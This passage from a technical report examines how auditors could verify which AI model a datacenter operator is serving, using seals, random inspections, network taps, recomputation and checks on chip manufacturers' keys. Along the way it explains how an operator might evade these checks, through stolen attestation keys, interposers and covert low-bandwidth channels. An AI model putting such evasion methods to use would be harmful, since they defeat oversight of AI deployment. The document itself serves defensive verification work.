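The module is designed to stop thieves from taking the weights, which the operator in the running example already has. It is attractive for an audit because of its write-once store. The auditor could watch the operator load the approved weights, and from then on a quote would only have to identify which module was answering. The operator would have no measurement in main memory to falsify and no link between CPU and GPU to fake. The first three of the auditor's premises would then depend only on whether anyone had opened the module.

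In exchange, the operator would lose a lot of flexibility. AI companies update their models often, and each update would need a new module or a reloading procedure that the auditor could monitor. The module would also be harder for safety researchers to study. They often want information about a model's internal calculations, but the module would return as little of it as possible to prevent users from reconstructing the model. The module also would not prevent or reveal the use of unsealed servers elsewhere.

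A related idea could give the auditor the leverage that an ordinary cloud tenant has. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such hardware, Dalrymple (2025) suggests encrypting the weights of very large models during training and releasing them only after the model passes its evaluations. The operator would then never hold an unencrypted copy of an unapproved model. The scheme could also let the operator run a model but not retrain it. This would work only if the training cluster consisted of protected chips and the operator had no other cluster of similar size.

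Other efforts to harden AI datacenters assume that the owner is on the defenders' side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and for accelerators that keep protecting a model even under physical attack. Auditors would benefit if manufacturers built those accelerators, but the shielded racks would help auditors less because the operator holds the keys to the racks.

### Heat, repairs, false alarms and cost

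A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them can produce nearly 10 kilowatts, all of which has to leave through a wall with no gaps an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for the wall. If it sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it encloses the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the case, with a radio sensor to monitor the foam's shape. For liquid, a closed loop could stay inside the case and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. The high-speed cables between servers also have to pass through the wall.

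Repairs may be the more stubborn problem, because it would be safest never to open the enclosure. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware faults. Suppose that 78 percent of all the stops had required a technician to open a server. With eight GPUs each, that is 2,000 servers, so the rate per server would be

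(466 × 0.78 / 2,000) × (365 / 54) ≈ 1.2 openings a year

This estimate is too high, since a restart clears many faults. But even at a quarter of that rate, technicians at a site with 1,250 servers would open one nearly every day, and each opening would need a witness and a new seal. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside the enclosure so that the system can keep running when a few fail. That works better in a rack where every GPU connects to central switches than in Google's grid of TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

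The more often tamper sensors give false alarms, the less drastic a response the operator can tolerate. If a datacenter had 10,000 GPUs, each in its own enclosure with a sensor that gave a false alarm once every hundred years on average, it would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a GPU, the operator would lose about 3 percent of its GPUs over a three-year life.

Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. The cost of that sensor alone would therefore put a self-destructing enclosure over the 1 to 2 percent limit.

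### Whether evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that whether hardware should show tampering or respond to it depends on what the hardware is for. Verification checks what the operator has already done. A company or state that wants a clean report is a covert adversary, and a seal that will probably reveal its tampering is enough to deter it. That includes states in a treaty, because a state that cheats openly leaves nothing to verify. Enforcement has to limit what the operator can do in the future, even if it decides to break its promise openly. Such an operator doesn't care about broken seals, so the chip has to stop working, or "fail bricked" in Dalrymple's words, before the operator can remove the guarantee processor.

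The case for tamper evidence is strong when cheating takes many machines. Suppose an operator has opened half of its 1,250 servers, and the seals are so poor that an inspector recognizes only half of the openings. Each randomly chosen inspection then has a one-in-four chance of exposing the tampering, and the chance that 16 inspections all miss it is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1 percent. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that although specialists can reportedly defeat some Cold War seals, doing so unnoticed on a large fraction of a datacenter's accelerators would be much harder.

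Stolen keys weaken this argument, because an operator who copies the key from one listed server can use it to produce quotes for many others. The same 16 inspections would have less than a 1 percent chance of catching that one opened server, so the auditor would have to rely on noticing its processor identifier on too many users' connections. Inspections also reveal tampering late, since a broken seal found at a yearly inspection puts a year of quotes in doubt.

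Anyone who finds a way to trigger a destructive response to tampering can destroy a datacenter, and Petrie and Aarne worry that a state involved in the design might plant such a trigger. Dalrymple would require that no authority have a secret means of shutting down the owner's machines. Ansari thinks the main objection to chips that a regulator could disable remotely is political, since few states would accept foreign control over the shutdown. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports tests of physical destruction that needed licensed specialists and federal, state and local permits.

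For the auditor in the running example, the best response would probably be a milder one, in which the enclosure erases only the attestation key and leaves the GPUs working. The auditor would learn of an intrusion remotely, as soon as the server failed to answer a nonce, instead of at the next inspection. A false alarm would require a visit and a new key but no replacement hardware, and nobody would gain the power to destroy a datacenter. A PUF in the enclosure could provide this response without a battery, which is why Petrie and Aarne describe it as a mixture of evidence and response.

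PUFs are less suited to enforcement. Losing the key when a chip is opened would disable the chip only if the key protected something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and one copy would unlock every chip of that type. A leaked copy would not restore a server's attestation key, so the auditor would still see that the machine had stopped attesting. But the operator could keep using the machine, and a state that left a treaty would keep all its GPUs.

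## Inspection, monitoring and recomputation

Seals, sensors and attestation keys are all in a building the operator controls. An auditor who doubts them can send people to open machines and watch the doors, or repeat some of the operator's computations to see whether the answers match. These checks cover only a sample of the machines or the work. A sample is enough if the operator would lose more from being caught once than it would gain by cheating.

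### Why a partial check can deter

For a covert adversary, cheating doesn't pay when

q × C > G

where q is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell developed the underlying model. Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to AI datacenters.

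Suppose the operator in the running example would save $2 million a year by serving a compressed copy during busy hours. If discovery meant a $50 million fine, a 4 percent chance of detection each year would cancel the expected gain. If the company thought its lawyers could reduce the fine to $10 million, the chance of detection would have to be 20 percent. A regulator may find it cheaper to ensure that the full fine is enforced than to hire five times as many inspectors.

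The formula gives less assurance when the operator is a state, because a military advantage might be worth more to it than any penalty the other parties could impose. In that case, even a 90 percent chance of detection would not deter it.

Cankaya points out that a covert adversary, unlike an open attacker, can't keep retrying, because the first failed attempt exposes them. The auditor can therefore combine several imperfect checks. Three independent checks that each catch 30 percent of attempts would together catch 66 percent. But an operator can build a replica of the auditor's equipment, rehearse in private, and use only the methods that got past every check. Rehearsal helps least against random selection, because the operator can't know which machine or answer the auditor will pick.

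### How many machines to open

If the operator has altered a fraction p of its servers and an inspector opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1 percent of servers altered and 300 inspections, the chance of finding at least one altered server is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Fleet size barely affects this result, so 300 inspections work about as well for 100,000 servers as for 10,000. At the 1,250-server datacenter from earlier sections, 300 inspections would find at least one of 12 altered servers about 96 percent of the time, but the inspector would have to open almost a quarter of the servers.

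Rarer tampering takes far more work to find, as Cankaya's figures show:

| Inspections | Chance of a find if 1% are altered | Chance of a find if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered server they open. If they recognize only half, 300 inspections give a 78 percent chance of finding one, and reaching 95 percent takes about 600. If the operator has copied a key and removed the interposer, the server will look normal inside, and the inspector would have to find a damaged seal or an unexplained visit instead.

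The figures also assume that the operator can't predict the sample. The auditor should get the full list of servers before drawing the sample, and should already have someone watching the racks when it does. If inspectors tend to skip servers that are awkward to reach or busy serving customers, the operator will learn where to put the altered ones.

Inspections can be spread over the year. With 25 inspections a month, the chance of detecting fraud on 1 percent of the servers is 22 percent in the first month and 95 percent by the end of the twelfth, provided that the operator continues the fraud throughout.

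### Custody from delivery to retirement

Inspectors can recognize an altered server only if they know what an unaltered one looks like, so the auditor would start by photographing and X-raying the boards of each new server and comparing the images with a reference set from the manufacturer. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a guide to checking that a delivered computer's internal components are genuine, using information that the vendor stored in the device. This check should catch swapped parts, but it might miss an interposer that only reads signals, since adding one might not change the stored information. *There's Waldo* (2025) proposes a non-invasive test that could complement the images. It measures a circuit board's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, and uses machine learning to identify the modified component.

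Next, a supervised factory reset gives each Intel server a new key. A reset can't do the same for AMD's and Nvidia's chips, because their keys come from secrets fixed at the factory. The auditor therefore has to make sure that the operator never had unsupervised access to these chips, for example by choosing them at random from a shipment that arrives sealed from the manufacturer. The auditor then seals each server's case and adds the server to the list of accepted machines.

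Once the servers are running, cameras would cover the racks, and electronic locks would log everyone who enters. The auditor should control the recordings, since an operator could edit its own. Cankaya also proposes monitoring the building's perimeter and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers.

The door log is more useful when the auditor compares it with the attestation record. Fitting an interposer forces a restart, which changes the key p. If a new key appears when no repair was scheduled, the auditor can ask to see the footage.

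Repairs would take up most of the staff's time. If technicians open a server nearly every day, as Meta's failure rates suggest, the auditor would need a permanent on-site witness. For each repair, the witness would check the old seal, photograph the inside, put the replacement part through the delivery checks, and apply a new seal. If the server had been out of sight at any point, its keys would need replacing too. These openings can't count toward the 300 inspections, because the operator decides which servers to report as broken.

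A retired server still holds certified keys. If it stays on the auditor's list, the operator can take it to a workshop, extract a key without time pressure, and use that key to keep answering the auditor as if it were the server. The auditor should remove the server from the list the day it is retired and watch the processor being destroyed.

People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedent. For example, inspectors could learn about tampering by interviewing a technician who had fitted a hundred interposers.

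### Apple's checks on its own servers

Apple already takes several of these steps for the servers behind Apple Intelligence, the AI service on its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server in its threat model, which Intel's and AMD's threat models do not.

Apple inventories each server's components at the factory and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the datacenter, several Apple teams check it again against independent sources of data while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and users' devices refuse to send data to any server without one.

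Apple assumes that an attacker may compromise a few servers, so it limits what the attacker would gain. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. The load balancer can't identify the user, so it can't direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. An auditor would also want this property, called non-targetability. Outsiders can test statistically whether the load balancer selects servers fairly.

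The example shows that a large company can image, seal and certify the servers of a working AI service. It is weaker evidence about an operator under suspicion, because Apple designs the chips, owns the servers and signs the certificates. A user who distrusts Apple can rely only on the outside observer. To adapt the scheme, an auditor would have to replace the observer and be able to veto a certificate. The auditor would also need rules for repairs, which Apple's account doesn't cover.

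In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's datacenters. Google announced the collaboration in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Nvidia GPUs with Intel processors running TDX, the technology whose keys TEE.fail extracted. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to pass it. This precaution is useful for any auditor, but an operator that owns the machine has physical access to both vendors' chips. Apple doesn't mention imaging or sealing Google's servers.

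### Seals on nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with suspicious owners for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals on containers and equipment so inspectors can tell, months later, whether anybody has opened them. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 sites. Inspectors can verify its newer aluminum and polycarbonate seal on the spot, unlike the traditional copper and brass one. The newer seal needs no battery or electronics, and the IAEA says that unique patterns etched into its parts prevent anyone from copying or replacing it undetected.

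The precedent shows that states will accept foreign seals and inspectors at sensitive sites, and that a simple device can preserve an inspector's knowledge between visits. Seals like these would suit an AI server because they contain no software for the operator to hack.

But a container of spent fuel can sit untouched for years, while a server needs cooling, cables and repairs. If the seal on a fuel container looks suspicious, inspectors can also count what is inside to see whether any material is missing. Stealing an attestation key leaves nothing missing, and inspectors have no equivalent way to count the copies, so they depend entirely on the seal to detect the theft.

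Seals also protect only what the state has declared. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that for 61 states in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Undeclared AI servers raise the same difficulty. Safeguards also depend on access. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many Iranian facilities unaffected by the June military attacks, but that full inspections had not yet resumed.

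### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

The auditor learns from custody only that nobody has touched the machines. To learn what the machines computed, the auditor could repeat some of the work. Scher and Thiergart considered this in 2024 and called the infrastructure it needs "a tall order", because both sides would have to trust the datacenter that repeats the work. Cankaya's proposal is meant to work without that mutual trust. It builds on the cable-monitoring design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, and assumes the worst case, in which the operator and the auditor are rival states that would steal each other's secrets.

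Applied to the running example, it would work like this:

1. The auditor installs a network tap, a device that copies traffic, on the link between a group of servers and the outside world.
2. The tap hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the traffic behind them.
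4. The operator feeds that traffic into a small guarded room in its own building, with no connection to the outside except a few controlled links.
5. Computers in the room confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, run the questions through the approved model, and compare the results with the recorded answers.
6. The room releases only a short verdict, and only if the computers agree on it.

The hashes commit the operator to a record of its outgoing traffic before it knows which part the auditor will check. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the one it sent, the parties have to find out why.

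The room contains at least three sets of computers, which the operator, the auditor and a third party supply separately. Each party trusts its own set, and a hidden flaw in one would show up as a disagreement between their results. The sets must have little hardware or software in common, or a single flaw could affect them all.

The tap belongs to the auditor, so the operator has reason to suspect that it leaks secrets. An optical splitter gives the operator an exact copy of what the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record and checks that the signal contains nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so the operator passes the signal through its own repeater, which converts the light to electricity and back. A second splitter lets the auditor's equipment check that the repeater has changed nothing. Both sides have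 to trust the splitters, but a splitter is only fused strands of glass, which anyone can examine under a microscope.

Fast AI chips are too complicated for anyone to vouch for, but running the model in the room requires them. Cankaya proposes giving the chip the input but not the recorded output, so that a compromised chip can't copy the output it is supposed to reproduce. A much simpler device, which the auditor can check thoroughly, compares the two outputs.

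### What recomputation catches

Suppose the operator serves a compressed copy and conceals this with attestation quotes forged using a stolen Intel key. The tap still records the compressed copy's answers. When the auditor has a sample of them recomputed with the approved weights, some of the results will differ from the recorded answers. The stolen key doesn't help the operator, because the comparison uses no secret from the operator's chips.

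Recomputation also catches a measurement that DDRop or Mior falsified, a borrowed GPU quote, a feature flag outside the measured software, and a load balancer that sends the public's questions to unapproved servers behind the tap. It catches these because it tests a machine's outputs, whereas attestation describes what the machine loaded at startup.

Checking a random sample of answers can also catch cheating that inspecting a random sample of servers would probably miss. If the operator opened one of 1,250 servers to steal its key, 300 random inspections have only a 24 percent chance of including that server. But if the operator uses the stolen key to disguise a compressed copy of the model that answers a tenth of the public's questions, then a tenth of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that 50 random checks all miss them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

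That figure assumes that a wrong model always produces a different output, but a compressed copy may well give the same short answer as the original. Cankaya therefore suggests that the operator also record a condensed form of the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers behind each answer, because these can differ even when both versions answer "yes".

Custody also becomes easier, but someone still has to guard the taps and confirm that no traffic bypasses them. Cankaya thinks that for serving users, each monitored group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. A datacenter with 10,000 GPUs in groups of 250 would have 40 boundaries to watch instead of 1,250 servers to keep shut.

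### Why honest answers may not match

An honest operator could fail the test because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A GPU adds millions of numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is divided among GPUs, and how many users' questions the server processes together. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

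The auditor could accept answers that are statistically close enough. Cankaya cites DiFR, a method that can detect a change in a model's numerical precision this way and so should catch many compressed copies. But any tolerance could let a dishonest operator make a change too small to notice or hide a message in the choice between near-equal tokens.

Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. The operator would record the chip type, the weights in the format it served, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the running record can be one whole number per step. Software on a different processor can then imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using an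 emulator not yet optimized for speed. The GLM-5.1 model from the eight-GPU trial is nearly 200 times larger. The operator must also avoid software in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. If the service chooses tokens at random, the operator has to save the random numbers as well.

### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the guarded room. It would let the auditor verify that a given answer came from the weights with a given hash, without disclosing the weights. The auditor's machines would only check the proof, so they would never handle the operator's secrets. The tap would still be necessary, because the proof doesn't show that the operator sent that answer to anybody.

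Producing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. Cankaya uses proving times from zkLLM, a 2024 system, and proving may have become faster since. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one GPU produces about 108 proofs per day.

Proving every answer would take too much computation, but proving a sample is feasible. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 of them, or 0.05 percent, to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's answers came from something other than the approved model.

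In zkLLM's tests, proof time grew roughly with the square root of model size. GLM-5.1 has about 57 times as many parameters as the Llama model, so if the trend held that far, each proof would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes on the same GPU. Eight such GPUs would produce about 114 proofs a day, enough to rule out fraud in more than 2.6 percent of answers. The operator would need a second eight-GPU machine to check the first at that level, a large expense for a small service but a trivial one for a large fleet.

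Rounding is a harder obstacle than computational overhead. These proofs use whole numbers, so they describe a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The model's quality hardly changes, but its answers won't always match the recorded ones. Reproducing the GPU's rounding inside the proof would fix this, but Cankaya regards how to do so as an open problem. Standard proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

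### Expense, confidentiality and false alarms

The arrangement is still a design, and nobody knows what it would cost. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The lower figure is within what Petrie and Aarne think operators would accept in normal circumstances. The computers for recomputing a few hundred answers a day should be cheap compared with the datacenter. Guards and resident witnesses are a running cost and may not be cheap.

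The operator's worry about confidentiality is reasonable, because the guarded room would hold its weights and its customers' conversations next to the auditor's equipment. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter there. A malicious computer could leak one bit by disagreeing with the others at a chosen moment, so the parties would have to agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

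Recomputation also affects customers' privacy, because the operator must keep their requests, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the auditor might ask about them. Apple's service promises to delete each request once it has answered it. A company that makes such a promise would have to break it to submit to recomputation, unless it kept only the requests of customers who had agreed.

A domestic assessor could manage with much less equipment if the operator is willing to rely on a contract and the courts to protect its secrets. The assessor could then replace the three sets with one sealed computer that it owns, and leave out the repeaters and extra splitters.

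Ambiguous alarms may be the most damaging problem, because they weaken deterrence directly. A mismatch could mean fraud, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If the auditor checks 300 answers a day and honest errors cause a mismatch once in 10,000 checks, there would be about 11 false alarms a year. An auditor who treated each one as a violation would soon lose the operator's cooperation. But if the operator expects to explain away half of the real detections, q is in effect halved.

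Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical errors, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a definite finding of error or malice. The pattern of mismatches should help distinguish the two, because cosmic rays strike at random, while a compressed copy that runs during busy hours would produce mismatches during those hours.

Simpler monitoring has the same weakness. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training from a datacenter's power use and network activity with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Ansari found no published study of how often detection from power use alone gives false alarms.

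### Links that nobody monitors

Recomputation covers only the traffic that passes through a tap. An operator could avoid the taps by running a second cable out of the building, which inspectors should be able to find. The operator could also send data by radio or over the power lines, which is harder to rule out. Cankaya thinks blocking every such channel is unrealistic and aims to keep them below about a kilobit a second with filters, shielding and jamming.

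Moving the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2's weights at a kilobit a second would take about 140 years, and no public service could run over such a link. But text needs much less capacity. If a model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens, each takes about 17 bits, so the link could carry nearly 60 tokens a second. That is enough for a few people to use a forbidden model in secret. Such use would hardly concern an assessor checking a public service, but it might well concern a treaty inspector.

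The connections between servers inside a monitored group are another gap. They carry far more data than the outside link, so tapping them would be expensive, and Cankaya leaves such taps out of the basic design. The servers could therefore do undeclared work among themselves as long as little data had to leave the group.

An auditor can look for other work on a server by filling its memory with random data that the auditor supplies, then requesting random pieces and timing the replies. If something else is taking up the memory, the server has to fetch the missing pieces from another machine, which takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 0.2 or less from its own memory. Filling the fast memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, during which the group could serve no users, and filling the disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network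 can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

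## When the chip's manufacturer must also be doubted

Seals, witnesses and a list of accepted machines help the auditor only if the certificates used to verify the quotes belong to real chips. The auditor's sixth premise is therefore that the manufacturer has certified no false keys, which guarding the server room cannot ensure.

A manufacturer that wanted to help the operator could certify a new key and copy an accepted server's identifier into the certificate, since the issuer decides what a certificate contains. An auditor who had recorded the server's real certificate would notice that the public key was different. But if the manufacturer has kept the secret from which the real chip derives its key, it could derive the same key and give it to the operator, and the forged quotes would match the auditor's record. The auditor therefore needs to know whether manufacturers keep these secrets,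 as well as which keys they certify.

### What manufacturers generate and keep

Eight-GPU servers usually have two processors, and Intel (2021) explains that such machines create their own platform keys when they are assembled in the field. The processors use these keys to derive the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys. The operator sends Intel a registration file containing the platform keys, so Intel receives the secret used to derive the PCK.

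Whether Intel keeps that secret depends on how the operator registers the server. According to Intel's documentation for the service, Intel stores the platform keys if the operator registers the server directly. If the operator instead includes the registration file in a certificate request, Intel discards the platform keys as soon as it has derived the PCK. The certificate contains a flag, CachedKeys, that shows which happened. An auditor can already read the flag and could require it to be "false" for every server whose registration it supervises, but it would still have to trust Intel to have discarded the keys.

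Intel mentions deriving only the public half of the PCK. But in this type of signature, software computes the public key from the private one, so anyone with the platform keys can very probably compute both, though this is an inference that Intel does not confirm. For single processors, Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a data-analysis product, states that Intel knows each chip's root provisioning key because attestation requires it.

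Intel says in a support article that it removes all traces of the Root Seal Key after burning it into the processor, but outsiders can't check this. The key protects data that enclaves store on disk, which matters to a hospital, but it doesn't sign quotes.

AMD does not say what it keeps, but the way it issues certificates implies that it can find the public key a chip will have under new firmware without contacting the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's server generates each chip's certificate when a customer asks for it, and customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet. A table in the same document lists an error for such requests, so the service may be stricter in practice.

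AMD could in theory have recorded every possible public key at the factory. On its Milan and Genoa processors, a request contains three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which gives

128³ × 256 ≈ 537 million combinations

At 49 bytes per public key, the list would take up about 26 gigabytes for each processor sold. AMD is much more likely to keep a secret for each chip and compute the keys on request.

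Published sources directly describe the origin of AMD's other signing key, which it issues to cloud companies. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) states that the key is derived from a seed unique to each combination of cloud company and processor model. The confidential-computing company enclaive adds that AMD's key service maintains the seeds. The certificate names the cloud company but doesn't identify a chip, so it is of little use to an auditor with a list of accepted processors. The two kinds of certificate have different names, and the auditor should accept only the chip-specific kind.

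Nvidia publishes less about its GPUs. Nvidia's documentation for its switch trays, which are networking hardware, describes certificate authorities at each factory that issue device identities directly. If Nvidia certifies GPUs the same way, someone who controlled one factory might obtain false identities without help from anyone at headquarters.

### Operators that make their own chips

Some operators design the chips they use. Amazon's Nitro system is the clearest example, because all of its attestations end at Amazon's own root key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* praises it as easy to verify, with one signed document and one chain, and notes that only Amazon can produce such a document. This is not a problem for a customer who already trusts Amazon. But if Amazon were the operator under audit, it would be vouching for itself. An auditor of a Google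 model running on Google's TPUs would have the same problem.

A self-signed attestation quote can still reveal that a company has accidentally mixed up model versions, but if the company is determined to cheat, the quote adds almost no assurance beyond the company's word.

The auditor can check today where each certificate chain ends, and should treat a chain that ends at the operator or an affiliate as the operator's own claim. If an Intel or AMD processor controls the accelerators, the auditor has another company's signature on the software that loads the weights, but not on what the accelerators then do with them. The operator could also let an outside firm witness the creation of each accelerator's key and sign the certificate. That would guard against false certificates, but not against a chip the operator had designed to deceive.

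### Help that a government orders

The essay on permissionless TEEs argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain the root key material for every processor they ship. It says a national security letter could then force them to disclose the keys of particular machines, but calls this speculative. The documents on registration and certificates at least partly support the claim that the manufacturers retain this material. The legal claim is weaker because the essay doesn't establish that a signing key counts as a record, though a new law could plainly cover keys.

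The manufacturer might resist an order to certify a false key more strongly than an order to hand over a stored one, because it would have to lie to everyone who relies on its certificates. But either kind of help would be much harder to notice than a physical attack. Nobody would have to open a server or break a seal, and perhaps only a few of the manufacturer's staff would know.

In a domestic audit, the government usually wants the regulator to learn the truth, so it has little reason to order a forgery unless the operator is doing secret work for it. Under a treaty, the government itself may be cheating. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors headquartered in one country would probably be unacceptable, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

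Requiring CachedKeys to be "false" would reduce what a government could seize later, provided that Intel deletes the keys. It would not help if the government had already secretly ordered Intel to copy the keys as they arrived, and an inspector has no way to test for such an order.

### Changes hidden in the silicon

Even if a manufacturer's managers are honest, its chips could contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change that someone made to the design or at the factory. Cankaya cites researchers who made trojans by altering dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The researchers added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the trojans are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

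A forger's best target would be the circuit that generates random numbers. If its output looked random but the forger could predict it, the forger could work out the secret keys that the chip generated. The chip would still pass every ordinary test, and its certificate would be genuine.

A company that wants to save on serving costs is unlikely to use a hardware trojan, since somebody would have to plant it well before the servers reached the datacenter. A state could plan that far ahead. *About the Trustless TEEs category*, an introduction on a Flashbots forum, says that no TEE available today can assure users that the hardware contains no trojan. Cankaya finds the record in nuclear arms control equally discouraging, because researchers there have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

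### Publishing the design

One response is to publish the design of the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its keys and makes the first checks at startup. GlobalPlatform (2026) dates OpenTitan to 2018 and calls it the first open-source project of this kind. The nonprofit lowRISC, which hosts the project, reports that the Earl Grey chip is in mass production and expects work on its successor to continue through the first half of 2027. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, announced in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it would test OpenTitan against physical and logical attacks.

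Other projects are closer to the kind of hardware in the auditor's server. Caliptra is an open root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own products, and ABI Research describes an AMD-led project to write open firmware on top of it for servers and accelerators. The Quantum Insider's *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona* (2026) reports on a collection of open designs meant for AI and datacenter chips, among other uses. The collection is backed by Meta and Qualcomm, among others, and includes two roots of trust whose finished designs are for TSMC's 3-nanometer process.

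An auditor can read these designs today and look for weaknesses in how the chip creates and uses its keys. Confirming that the chip in the server matches the design is harder. According to *Trustless TEE update. August 24*, many supposedly open projects release only the code that describes what a circuit should do. To compare a chip with its design, an inspector also needs the layout files, which contain the shapes the factory prints.

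Even if a chip matched Caliptra's published design perfectly, the match would cover only the root of trust. The memory encryption that TEE.fail and DDRop exploited is in another part of the processor, whose design remains closed. An open design also doesn't limit who can sign certificates, so a company could build Caliptra exactly as published and still certify a false key.

### Looking inside the chip

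An inspector with the layout files could photograph the chip in infrared light and compare the images with the files. This doesn't damage the chip, so the inspector could examine the processors that the operator will use. Destructive tests can cover only a sample, and would miss a trojan in chips made for one customer unless the sample came from that customer's delivery.

*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Andrew Huang's blog bunnie studios, reports that infrared images of a 22-nanometer chip were too coarse to distinguish individual memory cells. The images could still put a limit on how many cells a block of memory contained. This is useful because a designer could hide malicious code in undeclared memory, and an inspector who knows how much memory exists can check that the software accounts for all of it.

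Today, an auditor could use infrared to look for extra memory in a simple, older type of chip with a published layout, but a current server processor has much finer features and no published layout. The method would probably miss dopant changes in either chip, since they don't alter the visible layout.

### Keys that the factory never chose

A physically unclonable function (PUF) could keep the manufacturer from having a copy of the chip's key, because the key comes from silicon variations that the factory doesn't choose, and the chip never has to send the key to anyone. Gloria Z sees PUFs as the main way to avoid trusting manufacturers about where keys come from.

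Somebody still has to confirm that a public key belongs to a real chip. The auditor, the operator and a third party could watch the chip's first start, read out the public key, and each sign a certificate for it. A later quote would count only if its key had all three signatures, so the manufacturer could not add a machine that does not exist by itself. Intel's two-processor servers already generate their platform keys in the field, where witnesses could be present, but they then send the secret to Intel. If they sent only a public key, Intel could certify the server without being able to impersonate it.

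These keys still require trust in the chip's design, because a dishonest manufacturer could build a circuit that appears to read silicon variations but actually computes a key the manufacturer knows. An auditor would need an open design and an inspection to rule that out. Outsiders can get neither for current Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips, and an auditor cannot replace the manufacturer's certificate with witnesses' signatures.

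The Trustless TEE programme, which Flashbots researchers started with *Project T-TEE*, aims to combine all three remedies. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, the Belgian university UCLouvain and its partner SIMPLE-Crypto are working on a four-year project to develop a signing chip that derives its key from variations in its silicon. The company Fabric Cryptography is leading work on a complete new TEE, which needs a feasibility study before anyone starts to build it. Flashbots has written that a verifiable supply chain is within reach, but the programme has produced nothing an auditor can install today and is unlikely to produce a processor for AI servers for years.

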